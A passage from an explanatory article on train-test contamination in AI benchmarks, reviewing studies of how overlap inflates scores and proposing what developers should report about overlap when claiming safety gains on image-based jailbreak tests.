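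Other results suggest that developers underestimate the problem. The same Llama report found high contamination and a large estimated effect for two other tests, PiQA and HellaSwag. Singh and colleagues conclude that contamination affected scores more than many developers had reported, probably because the developers' searches missed too much of it. They also found that searches missed contamination when they ignored text that appeared only once in the training data.

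Wei and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the effect of a single copy because they assigned copies to test items at random, whereas the matched items in the comparison by Singh and colleagues may have been easier to begin with. But both studies concern copies spread through huge pretraining datasets, and safety fine-tuning uses far less data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning a language model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks. The model's average score was 10.8 points higher than after training on 15,000 clean examples. The copied items made up about 27% of the training data, so the result shows that heavy contamination during fine-tuning can raise scores, but it doesn't measure the effect of a handful of copies.

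All of these results come from text-only capability tests. The closest precedent for safety is *Tulu 3* (2024), a report that compared the training prompts for a family of open language models with the models' safety tests. It counted a test item as matched if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example, and treated a training dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the items in any test. The developers then removed 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak, two safety datasets, but 5.4% of the prompts in a set of ordinary GPT-4 conversations, which a search of only the safety data would have missed.

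Whether an overlap matters therefore depends on the claim. If 2% of the items in the worked example were contaminated, the attack success rate on the rest could be at most 12.2%, which makes no practical difference to a 28-point gain. The same overlap could matter if a developer claimed to be 0.2 points safer than a competitor, or had promised to release the model only if the rate was 12% or lower. But in both cases, sampling error would be a bigger problem than the overlap.

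### What to report

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, propose that developers publish an overlap figure for every public test on which they report a score, with a clear description of the method, or else release the training data. Of the 30 developers they examined, only 9 did either. For an image-based safety test, readers also need to know what text came with the copies and how the model treats harmless requests. A full report would include:

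1. the training datasets searched at each stage, and any that the developer couldn't search, such as the image encoder's;
2. the detector, its threshold, the share of matches confirmed by eye, and the recall on planted copies for each kind of edit;
3. the number of test images with a copy and the number of test items that use them, separately for each benchmark;
4. how many of the copies came with refusals or warnings, with harmful help, and with ordinary captions;
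5. the attack success rate before and after safety fine-tuning on all items, matched items and clean items, with confidence intervals;
6. the refusal rate on harmless requests before and after, including harmless questions about the matched images;
7. results on at least one unrelated safety test and on reworded versions of the prompts.

Few readers will study the full list, so the sentence that states the gain should mention the overlap too. If the developer searched and found nothing, it could read:

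> Safety fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 12%. We searched the fine-tuning and image-text training data for copies of the 1,000 test images and found none. The same search found 60% of planted copies. We could not search the image encoder's training data.

If the developer found copies and corrected for them:

> Safety fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 12% on all 1,000 items. On the 850 items with no known copy in the training data, it reduced the rate from 40% to 13.8% (95% interval: 11.4% to 16.1%). Allowing for copies that our search probably missed, we estimate a rate of about 15% on items with no copy, a reduction of about 25 percentage points.

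If nobody has searched the training data:

> The attack success rate fell from 40% to 12%, but we do not know how many of the test images were in the training data, so this result may overstate or understate the model's safety on new images.
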